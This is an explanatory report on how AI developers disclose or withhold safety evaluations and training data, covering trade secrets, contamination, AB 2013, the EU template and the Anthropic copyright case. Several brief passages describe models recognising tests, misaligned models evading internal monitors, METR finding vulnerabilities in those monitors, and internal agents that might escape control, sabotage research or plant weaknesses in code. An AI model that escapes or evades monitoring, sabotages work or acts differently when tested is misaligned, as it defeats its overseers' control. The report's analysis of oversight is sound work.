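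According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Google spreads its safety claims for Gemini 3 Pro across a model card, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on methods. A reader who opens only the model card will miss much of the evidence.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on unreleased models, which matter because a company's own staff may use a powerful model long before its launch. Much of the report assesses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic sets out its case as a series of claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and then lists reasons it might be wrong. One is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also contains a review of the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. This review may catch errors, but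 it is hardly independent because Claude is the kind of system being assessed.

Even a careful system card describes the model only as it was when the company tested it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose about later changes. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one the company had tested. DeepSeek replaced the model behind its "deepseek-chat" service several times without changing the name. Five of the nine documented a way to request a fixed version, but a company can still change the filters and hidden instructions around it. So if the medical chatbot's maker had published a low Swahili error rate in March, the pharmacist still couldn't be sure it applied in November.

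Six of the nine developers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might discourage people from simply testing the chatbot again. OpenAI scored highest in this study, with 23 of 37 points, despite its below-average score on the Stanford index. OpenAI keeps better public records of its model versions than of its training data.

Some widely used AI products have no public model card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) describes a search for public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators, which found no model card for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. Among the products that had one, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A school or a parent can't tell from public documents whether the makers of the other products tested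 for this danger, though those products may still have safeguards.

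## Why do companies keep their evaluations confidential?

Companies probably never ran some of the tests missing from their system cards. They ran others but chose not to publish the results or the material outsiders would need to check them. Developers defend this by citing competition, security, the integrity of their tests, legal risk, reputation, and promises to customers and suppliers. Most of these are better reasons for withholding details of how a test works than for withholding its results.

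### The GPT-4 report

In 2019 OpenAI published its general method for GPT-2 but held back the finished model. In March 2023 it kept the method for GPT-4 secret too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long but gives no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

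Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that week that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but that it would matter more as models became more capable (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*). This admission was useful because outsiders can rarely tell which of a company's stated reasons is the real one.

OpenAI was much more open about test results. It published good scores and poor ones, including a rating in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. It also machine-translated a general-knowledge test into other languages and found that GPT-4 did better in Swahili than earlier models did in English. OpenAI could report these results without explaining how it had trained the model.

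Other developers have since also supported publishing some information while withholding sensitive details. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google recommended model cards and technical reports. But it urged the US government to oppose any disclosure duty that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products, or give adversaries a "roadmap" for getting past safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy at the time promised summaries of its evaluations "not including sensitive details". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded such policies, gave Anthropic 90% for sharing its results but 50% for replication, because the policy didn't require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

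### Trade secrets and competition

Under U.S. federal law (U.S. Code, 2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, an instruction for juries in the federal courts of California and other western states, divides this test into three questions: whether the information is actually secret, whether the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and whether its value comes from the secrecy.

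*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists training data, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work as possible trade secrets. Even the fact that a developer has achieved some capability can qualify, so an unpublished test result can too.

Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a trade secret ceases to exist once it is public. A competitor that reads a useful detail in a system card has done nothing wrong and can keep using it. A company that isn't sure whether a detail is valuable therefore has a reason to wait, because it can publish later but can't take the information back.

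Test results can reveal to competitors which training data works best. Suppose the maker of the medical chatbot trains one version on machine-translated Swahili text, another on text by Kenyan doctors, and a third on a mixture. The three versions answer 82%, 85% and 94% of the dosing questions correctly. A competitor that saw a table of all three scores would know which data to buy and could avoid two failed experiments. It would learn very little from the 94% score alone, which is for the version that parents use.

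Results for unreleased models are more sensitive. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, examined what companies could reveal about the models their staff use. They accept that such disclosures could alert competitors to a new training run long before the product is ready. News that a company had shifted much of its computing power to internal research could also push competitors to speed up. For most of this information, they suggest delaying disclosure briefly or rounding the figures, and giving the precise numbers only to regulators or outside evaluators.

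Companies don't always keep their evaluations confidential. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, it still published detailed test results and described a large jump in the model's hacking ability. It also disclosed that staff using the model reported a fourfold average gain in productivity. That figure would presumably interest competitors, but also customers and investors.

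Critics usually object that companies claim trade secrecy too broadly. Hattingh gives examples from other industries, where companies have claimed it for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workforce diversity data. Often nobody tests such a claim unless it reaches court, so a company can withhold something embarrassing and call it a trade secret. Villasenor (2025), in *John Villasenor Judiciary Subcommittee Testimony*, told US legislators that AI companies need trade secrets to protect their investments, but that the law also needs checks on overly broad claims.

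The AI developer xAI sued over a California law on training data, arguing that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not said what was distinctive about its own, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The case was before an appeals court in July, when the Knight Institute filed a brief arguing for greater transparency.

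The ruling was only preliminary and concerned datasets, not evaluations. But a developer seeking to protect a test result as a trade secret would presumably also have to explain how a competitor could use it. That would be difficult for a chatbot's error rate in Swahili. Hattingh thinks specific "nuts and bolts" information is the easiest to defend as a trade secret and general summaries the hardest.

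### Security

An attacker who knows how a company's safeguards work can look for ways around them. This is Google's "roadmap" argument, and it is strongest for evaluations of the safeguards, because a thorough report on such a test lists the attacks that succeeded.

How much an attacker can learn from a published evaluation depends on how detailed it is. Suppose a company reports that its filter blocks 97% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens. That figure is of little practical use to an attacker, but the prompts that got past the filter would be very useful. If the filter blocks only 60%, attackers can learn from the figure alone which product to try, and the company has a fair case for repairing the filter before it publishes.

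Reports on biological tests could also make more people aware of how to misuse AI to create biological threats, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. The forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) therefore sorts the information into what companies should tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private.

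Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch violations. A company can usually describe the training without exposing a particular weakness. Disclosing details of a monitoring system is riskier, because human attackers or a misaligned model could use them to avoid detection.

But secrecy also hides weaknesses from people who would help fix them. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar result at OpenAI. American and British government testers have also received non-public versions of the two companies' safeguards and found ways past them, and the companies used the findings to make repairs. All these testers had private access, so their work supports sharing the details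 with more experts, but not with everyone.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR accepted part of the security argument, acknowledging that transparency sometimes reduces security and that secrecy about a new model gives it some protection. A company need not announce a dangerous capability immediately, just as a researcher need not publish a software flaw the day they find it. But METR also argued that people a company puts at risk deserve to know what it is doing about the danger, and that independent experts should examine those measures.

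### Leaked test questions

When test questions leak into a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. It can make a worse model look better.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions it has never seen. If 30 of the 100 questions on a test were in its training data and it has memorized every answer, it gets those 30 right plus 60% of the other 70, which is 42, for a score of 72. A better model that can answer 68% of new questions, and has seen none of these, scores only 68.

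A private set of equally difficult questions would rank the models correctly. The first model's score would also fall from 72 to 60, which would expose the leak. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. If the questions are attacks and the model has learned to refuse the 30 published ones, the company may believe that 28% of attacks succeed when 40% of new attacks do.

Contamination is a practical problem even for companies that look for it. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam questions it used to test GPT-4 were in the model's training data, so it scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had accidentally been included in the training data, and it left the BIG-bench results out of the report.

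Keeping the questions private solves this problem, but then readers can't tell whether the questions were any good. *IBIB* (2026), a set of tests for business AI systems, describes its private questions as "unfalsifiable by the reader". Its developers all work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, and they scored eleven commercial products, so readers have good reason to want to check the questions. The developers use a cryptographic fingerprint to detect any change to the questions between tests, but this can't show that the questions were fair.

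*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests how well models resist jailbreaks, recommends publishing overall results and giving only affected organisations and authorised reviewers access to the detailed evidence. Its developers also worry about misuse, since people could use the test's working jailbreak prompts to attack models. A company could go a little further by releasing a sample of the questions, or the whole set once it has a replacement.

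Keeping a test private does not guarantee that its questions stay out of training data. When an outsider runs a private test on a hosted model, the questions pass through the developer's servers, so the outsider has to trust the developer not to save them for training. If the developer wrote the test, nobody else can rule out that the model was trained on the questions. A private test is therefore most convincing when an independent organisation holds it and the developer has agreed not to keep the questions.

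The reasons for keeping test questions private don't justify hiding the scores. *Evaluation Cards* asks evaluators to say what they withheld and why, and how they deal with the "file-drawer" problem, in which unfavourable results go unpublished. A company that keeps both its questions and its bad results private can protect its own interests while claiming to protect the test.

### Lawsuits

A test report can become evidence in a lawsuit. If a child is poisoned and the chatbot's maker had a report showing a 6% error rate for doses given in Swahili, the family's lawyer can argue that the company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. Without the report, the company can say that nobody could have foreseen the error.

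Wan and colleagues think this helps explain why far more companies publish tests of ability than tests of risk. But the pattern would look much the same if risk tests were expensive or few customers asked for them, so it is weak evidence for their explanation.

Confidentiality also protects companies less than it appears to. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other, so an unpublished result may reach the court anyway, along with proof that the company withheld it. Publishing can help the company's defence, because a hospital that bought the chatbot after reading a clear warning about Swahili doses has a weaker complaint than one that received no warning.

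Fear of lawsuits is an understandable reason for a company to keep its evaluations confidential, but not a good one. A company risks losing in court because an injured person may have a valid claim, and hiding the evidence leaves that person to bear the loss.

### Testing more and looking worse

A company that looks harder for flaws finds more of them. Suppose every safety test has a 5% chance of turning up something embarrassing, and two companies have equally safe products. The company that runs 100 tests will find about five problems. The one that runs 10 tests has a 60% chance of finding none. If both publish everything, most readers will probably conclude that the second product is safer.

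This is one of the better complaints that developers make, because the damage falls on the more careful company. Comparisons can also be unfair if one company tests its model with all its filters switched on and another tests the model without them. Researchers who compare products have to be careful too. *IBIB* publishes a ranking in which some commercial systems scored below 50, but does not name one underlying provider without written permission.

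Giving every company the same test would make the comparison fairer, which publishing less does not. Competitors sometimes agree to this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of how their internal AI agents might escape control. Charnock and colleagues describe it as the first such assessment to cover several companies. If a company publishes a list of the tests it has run, readers can also see when a lack of reported problems in Swahili means very little because nobody tested the language.

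Charnock and colleagues expect some developers to improve their safety practices so that they look like the best in the industry. But Charnock and colleagues also warn that a developer may point to a competitor with weaker rules as proof that its own are good enough.

### Promises to customers, suppliers and users

Some of the material in an evaluation belongs to other people. A hospital may have supplied patient questions for the Swahili test, a publisher may have licensed a medical textbook to the company, and parents typed their questions into the chatbot without expecting strangers to read them. In a 2023 comment to the US government, quoted by Martinez (2025), Anthropic warned that audits could expose trade secrets, intellectual property and "private data".

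Martinez describes how confidentiality agreements can conflict with a duty to disclose. Developers often sign these agreements with companies that license information to them or help test their models. The agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but may not allow disclosures that the law only permits. A company could break its contract by publishing too much or break the law by removing too much.

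These obligations rarely prevent a company from publishing an overall result. For one of its GPT-4 tests, OpenAI took 5,214 prompts that people had submitted to its products, removed those containing personal information, and asked reviewers to compare GPT-4's answers with its predecessor's. Reviewers preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time, a result OpenAI reported without publishing anyone's conversation. The main exception is a result for a very small group. If only one clinic in a town used the chatbot, an error rate for that town could identify the clinic and perhaps a patient.

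Companies also partly choose the terms of their contracts. Martinez recommends that developers and suppliers rewrite their agreements to explicitly allow safety disclosures, perhaps after notifying the supplier. A company that signs a new agreement without such a clause can't very convincingly claim later that the contract prevents disclosure. User privacy is a stronger reason for confidentiality, because users had no part in negotiating the terms.

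### Would a duty to publish discourage testing?

The risk of lawsuits and bad publicity gives companies a reason to hide bad results and to avoid looking for them. METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) sets out its views on what outsiders need to know. Charnock and colleagues credit METR with the worry that pressure to disclose could backfire, because companies that have to publish unfavourable findings about their internal practices may avoid examining those practices closely. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar concern about duties to hand over test results.

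This problem is more serious when companies can choose what to test. If they only have to publish what they find, they have a reason not to look. Requiring certain tests as well leaves them much less room to avoid looking, although a company could still run the tests half-heartedly.

Another response is to limit who sees the full findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving detailed reports to regulators and trusted evaluators, and summaries to the public. They think confidentiality can make developers less wary of scrutiny and more open with reviewers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers several other ways to share the findings of evaluators who work inside a company. The table compares four possibilities.

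| Who sees the full findings | What the public sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The developer only | Nothing | Nobody outside can tell whether it acted on them |
| The developer only | Confirmation that a review took place | Readers may mistake a review for approval |
| The developer and a regulator or trusted evaluator | A summary | Readers have to trust whoever wrote it |
| The developer, before publication | The report with sensitive passages removed | The developer may ask for too many redactions |

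More companies would probably take part in the narrower arrangements, because these carry less legal and reputational risk. But they also give less help to people deciding whether to use the product. A regulator who reads about the Swahili doses can order a fix, but a parent in Mombasa who sees only that "an independent review took place" may trust the chatbot more than before.

Companies that share evaluations with regulators also still risk their disapproval. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but argue that developers gain by finding weaknesses before they cause an incident. That is true only if the company plans to fix them, and part of the purpose of sharing is to let regulators disapprove when it doesn't.

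### Withholding a finding or only its details

For each reason, the next table separates a finding, such as "the chatbot gives the wrong Swahili dose in 6% of answers", from the details behind it.

| Reason | Does it justify withholding the finding? | Which details does it justify withholding? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Sometimes, for an unreleased model and for a limited time | Training methods, failed experiments, exact use of computing power |
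| Security | Sometimes, if news of the flaw would help attackers before a repair | Working attacks and the design of safeguards |
| Test integrity | No | Questions and answers still in use |
| Legal exposure | No | None |
| Reputation | No, though the company should have time to correct errors | None |
| Obligations to others | Rarely, if the result would identify someone | Private records, licensed material, some names |

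Only security can justify keeping a finding about a product from the people using it for long, and only if an attacker would benefit from learning it. No attacker would benefit from learning about the errors in the Swahili doses, so the company could publish the 6% error rate and the affected languages at once, while withholding the 500 test questions, the parents' messages and the recipe for its training data.

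A company has less reason to withhold a finding about an unreleased model if its staff already rely on the model for important work. Charnock and colleagues worry that such a model could sabotage research or insert weaknesses into code, which would affect people outside the company before any launch. Competitors' interest in the finding may justify disclosing it only to a regulator at first, but not withholding it entirely.

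Readers also need to know whether the withheld details would change their view of the finding. METR's report on the four companies stated that, except where noted, it had left out no redacted information important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the claim is more specific than "we removed sensitive information", and anyone who later saw the full text could tell if it was false.

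## Why is training data kept secret, and what does that hide?

The maker of the medical chatbot could disclose that the chatbot has a 6% error rate in Swahili without giving away anything that belongs to someone else, but publishing its training text would be harder. A training dataset consists mostly of things that other people wrote, photographed or said. It may include copyrighted textbooks, a parent's forum post about a sick child, or images that are illegal to possess. Publishing the dataset would spread this material further, so the main disclosure rules require only a description of the dataset.

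Even a description of training data can be valuable to competitors. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a copyright case against Anthropic, describes how the company chose books for its Claude models. Engineers looked at the books' languages, subjects and authors and copied selections into a "data mix". They trained models on different mixes and compared the effects of using more books, fewer books or different ones. A competitor that knew the final mix could skip those experiments. It would learn much less from a list of sources alone, although that list is what a copyright lawyer would most want to see.

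### What outsiders can't judge without the data

Tests can show that the chatbot gives worse advice in Swahili than in English, but not why. The company may have had too little Swahili medical text, or a translation program may have dropped the words "for adults" from a dosing table, and each problem needs a different fix. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which sets out the EU's disclosure rule, makes the related point about bias that companies building products on someone else's model can compensate for gaps in its data only if they know roughly what the data contains.

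People also can't find out what a model has learned about them. A parent can ask the chatbot about their own child, but a blank answer proves little, because the model may have memorised the forum post even if a filter keeps it out of the answer. In the Anthropic case, the authors argued that the models had memorised books almost word for word, and the judge assumed for the purpose of the ruling that they had. But the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy, because other software filtered its answers.

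Asking companies directly hasn't worked well either. Researchers at two California universities sent formal requests for personal data to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others. According to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, none of the replies addressed the request for training data.

Access to the data would also settle many arguments about contaminated tests, because outsiders could search it for the 500 dosing questions.

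### What the books lawsuit revealed

In August 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books. The lawsuit forced Anthropic to hand over internal documents, and the judge, William Alsup, used them in his June 2025 order.

Anthropic had built a central library from collections it knew were pirated. In early 2021, Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from a site called Library Genesis. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, but it kept the files. In 2024 it began to buy millions of printed books, cut off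 their bindings and scan them.

The evidence showed much more about what Anthropic had collected than about what it had used. When the authors asked which copies had gone into further uses, Anthropic objected that the request was too broad and said it could not count all its copying. It had earlier handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of various data mixes, but took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing about the spreadsheet when Alsup ruled, and he held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic.

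The ruling made the origin of the files legally important. Alsup decided that training on the books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. He decided that scanning purchased books was also fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. An author could not have found out by testing the finished model whether a particular book had been scanned from a purchased copy or pirated.

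Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' copyright case. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed. Anthropic must also destroy the data it took from the pirate sites, as eWeek's *Judge Preliminarily Accepts $1.5B Settlement for Authors in Anthropic Case* reported.

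The settlement list contains 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each before costs. That is far fewer than seven million, partly because the pirate collections contained many duplicates. Silicon Canals reported that the administrators had received claims for 91.3% of the works by mid-April 2026. So rights holders use a list of titles when they get one, at least when they can claim money.

### California's training data law

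The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, is based roughly on the idea that authors shouldn't need a lawsuit to learn what kind of data a company used. Since 1 January 2026, it has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to the Californian public to post a "high-level summary" of its training data online. The requirement covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and applies again after each substantial change. It also covers data used for testing, because the law counts testing as part of training. The law exempts systems that serve only security or aviation, as well as military and national security systems available only to the federal government.

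The law requires the summary to include twelve items. The table lists them alongside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a single short statement that covers all of the company's systems.

| Required item | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, data from users, trainers and researchers |
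| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual material |
| Copyright, trademarks, patents or public domain | Some of it may be under copyright and some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed it | No direct answer, only a mention of partners |
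| Personal information | Some of the data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some of the data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing, and the reason for it | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated | Yes |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The statement touches on nearly every item, but an author who reads it learns only that OpenAI may have used copyrighted work, which few people doubted. The date of first use is also unclear. It presumably refers only to systems that the law covers, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 before 2021.

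Other companies' disclosures have been similarly general. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, follows the law's headings in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), but describes its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's first statements did not give details about particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many developers to model their statements on those two.

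It isn't clear whether such answers satisfy AB 2013, which asks for a "high-level summary" but seems to call for names when it refers to "sources or owners". The law has no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points to the state's unfair competition law as the likely way to enforce it.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In the complaint, which Bloomberg Government quotes, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Its property argument is that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would amount to the state taking them unconstitutionally.

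xAI also relies on the right to free speech, which in the United States includes a right not to speak. It argues that California is compelling it to talk about how it builds Grok. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which courts judge by an easier test. It says they help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases might come from.

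On 4 March 2026, district judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI data disclosure law. He found that xAI had not said what made its datasets distinctive. He also treated the required summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win on free speech or any other constitutional ground.

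xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the arguments on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. It is a fair question, because AB 2013 requires documentation "including, but not be limited to" the twelve items. Popular AI found no decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeals court rules. Meanwhile the duty to publish remains in force.

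xAI has itself published a statement that names only broad groups of sources. It is hard to see which trade secret that statement destroyed, though xAI can reasonably worry that the state will ask for more if it wins.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, and the European Commission wrote a form for it. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, including open-source ones, and older models have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a maker's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

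The form is more specific than the Californian list. Developers have to give:

- the amount of text, images, audio and video, each in one of three broad ranges;
- the languages and the latest date of collection;
- the name of every large public dataset, which means one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type;
- the names and behaviour of their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and the period of collection;
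- the top 10% of the websites crawled, by amount of content (smaller companies list 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer);
- whether they used data from users, and from which products;
- the models that generated any synthetic data, if those models are on the market;
- how they respect requests not to use content, and how they remove illegal material.

The Commission protects trade secrets mainly by asking for less detail about private data. For licensed datasets, a developer only has to say that it has licences and which types of content they cover. It has to name other private datasets only if the public already knows about them. Developers don't have to reveal the data mix, and the ranges for reporting data size are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

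The thresholds can also hide sources that matter. Suppose a model uses 10 trillion tokens of public text and an average book has 100,000 tokens. Books3 would then make up about 0.2% of the text, far below the 3% at which a developer has to name a dataset. Five million books from Library Genesis would make up 5%, so the developer would have to name that dataset. But the form covers only data that a developer used for training, and Anthropic's liability came from keeping pirated books, whether or not it trained on them.

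Early compliance was poor among the largest companies. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled the form. They graded all five for transparency and usefulness, using 242 criteria. The Swiss Apertus models scored highest, with an A and an A+. Microsoft's document got a D and an F, partly because Microsoft answered a question about its data by saying that it follows the law on personal information.

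These grades show how well a developer filled in the form, which isn't quite the same as how much the public learned. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, scored well even though the form requires very little information about such data.

OpenAI published summaries of training content for some existing models shortly before enforcement began. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and the summary for GPT-5.2 came a day later. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines had some effect.

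### One summary and what a researcher would need

OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) a day before the model reached the European market. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which the medical chatbot runs on this model and a researcher wants to know why the chatbot gets doses wrong in Swahili.

| Subject | What OpenAI published | What the researcher would need |
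|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | The amount of Swahili medical text |
| Languages | Strong English coverage, substantial coverage of EU and other languages | The share of Swahili, and how much of it is machine translation |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl (an archive of web pages) and unnamed others | Names and versions, so as to search them for dosing advice |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site, such as research repositories and government resources | The names of the sites, including small ones |
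| Private data | Unnamed partners and a "diverse set of domains" | Whether it includes medical textbooks or patient records |
| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed other models | Whether a model wrote Swahili medical advice, and from what source |

Many of these gaps come from the form itself, which doesn't ask how much text there is in each language. But the instructions do ask for the names of websites and suggest attaching them as a file, whereas OpenAI described types of site. OpenAI could point out that the phrase "summarised narrative form" also appears in the Commission's notice. Even a full list might not help the researcher, because the site of a Kenyan clinic with two pages of dosing advice probably wouldn't be among the largest 10%.

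Some of OpenAI's answers are confusing. It ticked neither "yes" nor "no" when asked whether it had licences with rights holders, but added a box marked "Other" and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives. It said it had not used people's interactions with "the AI model" but had used data from its other products, naming ChatGPT. This presumably means that nobody outside the company had used Astra yet. The summary also dates the crawled data from about March 2013, before OpenAI existed, while the Californian statement says the company began collecting data in about 2018. Someone else may have gathered the oldest pages, but neither document explains the difference.

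### Would detailed lists invite lawsuits and copying?

Developers have good reason to expect lawsuits. A published list of books would give authors much of the evidence that Bartz and the others had to sue to get, and defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins.

For rights holders, that is a reason to publish the list, because they can't enforce their rights against copying they don't know about. The Commission says that helping them do so is one of the main purposes of its form. Alsup's ruling suggests that a developer has less to fear if it acquires its data lawfully, since Anthropic won on training and on the books it had bought. Other judges may take a stricter view of training, so a careful developer could still be sued over an honest list. But fear of a valid claim is a poor reason for secrecy, as it is with test results.

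Fear of copying is a better reason for secrecy, but it doesn't apply to all of the data. In the Ninth Circuit, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source, such as an archive of Swahili hospital leaflets that nobody else has found, but much less so for Common Crawl, which every large developer knows about.

The campaign group CAIDP, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This objection is strong against a company hiding where it got its data, but weaker against one hiding how it chose and weighted the texts, because those choices may be its own work even if it wrote none of the texts.

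There is also a practical objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In June 2026 Californian legislators were considering another bill, AB 412, which would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) sets out the group's case against it. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works to check against. Companies can register private software without showing the code to the public, and pictures on the web often come with no reliable information about who owns them. The group expects the requirement would mainly help the largest companies, which can best afford the work.

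That argument is convincing for web pages and images, but less so for books. Anthropic downloaded catalogues with titles, authors and ISBNs for two of its pirate collections, and made its own catalogue of the books it scanned. Most of the file names in Books3 also identified the book. A law could reasonably require titles where a developer already has them and website names where it doesn't.

However, rights holders and researchers need different information. An author wants to know whether one book is in the data, while a researcher studying the Swahili doses wants to know how much of each kind of text there is. A list of titles would answer the author's question but help the researcher very little. The researcher needs to know some of the proportions, which developers have the best reason to protect.

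### Checking the data without publishing it

Some arrangements would let people check a dataset that stays private. In the simplest, the developer answers individual questions. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website that isn't in the published list. Answering takes little effort and reveals little about the dataset, but it is voluntary. It also doesn't help a novelist whose book was on a pirate site, unless the novelist can guess which site to ask about.

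A searchable index would go further by letting people check whether the data contains a particular title, name or sentence, without showing them the rest. Authors could look up their books, and testers their test questions. But a competitor could enter a million website names and reconstruct the list of sources, and a stranger could check whether a particular person had posted on a forum for epilepsy patients. Requiring proof of identity and limiting the number of searches would reduce both risks. An exact search would still miss translations, so a search for an English leaflet might not find a machine translation of it into Swahili.

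A website can opt out in advance by using a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may not collect. OpenAI says that its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to respect this file, and that it also applies these signals to public web datasets where it can. Website owners can partly check this, because their server records show whether GPTBot visited, though not whether OpenAI got the same article from a partner or another site. Because each site's owner controls the file, an author can't use it to protect a book that a pirate site has copied.

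Inspection in a secure room would suit researchers better. The inspector would search the full dataset on a computer without an internet connection and take away only approved results, such as the number of Swahili medical documents and the share that were machine-translated. The company's mix of data would stay largely private, although any useful count reveals a little of it. The inspector would need enough time and computing power to search trillions of tokens, and some independence from the company that approves the results. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU form requires a developer to allow such an inspection.

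## Can outside evaluators check secret evidence on the public's behalf?

A company can show confidential evidence to an outsider whom the public has some reason to trust, and the outsider can publish conclusions. For example, an inspector in a secure room could count a developer's Swahili medical documents without anyone publishing them. The same arrangement can cover safety tests, internal incidents and research plans. Readers get a better-informed opinion than they could form themselves, and competitors and attackers learn little they can use.

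Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a developer would let outside evaluators check secret evidence. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but for the usual security and competitive reasons it won't publish everything relevant to safety.

Outside evaluators have to keep the secrets that companies share with them. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies still have some reason to worry, because each extra organisation that holds their secrets is another place to steal them from. In August 2026 METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

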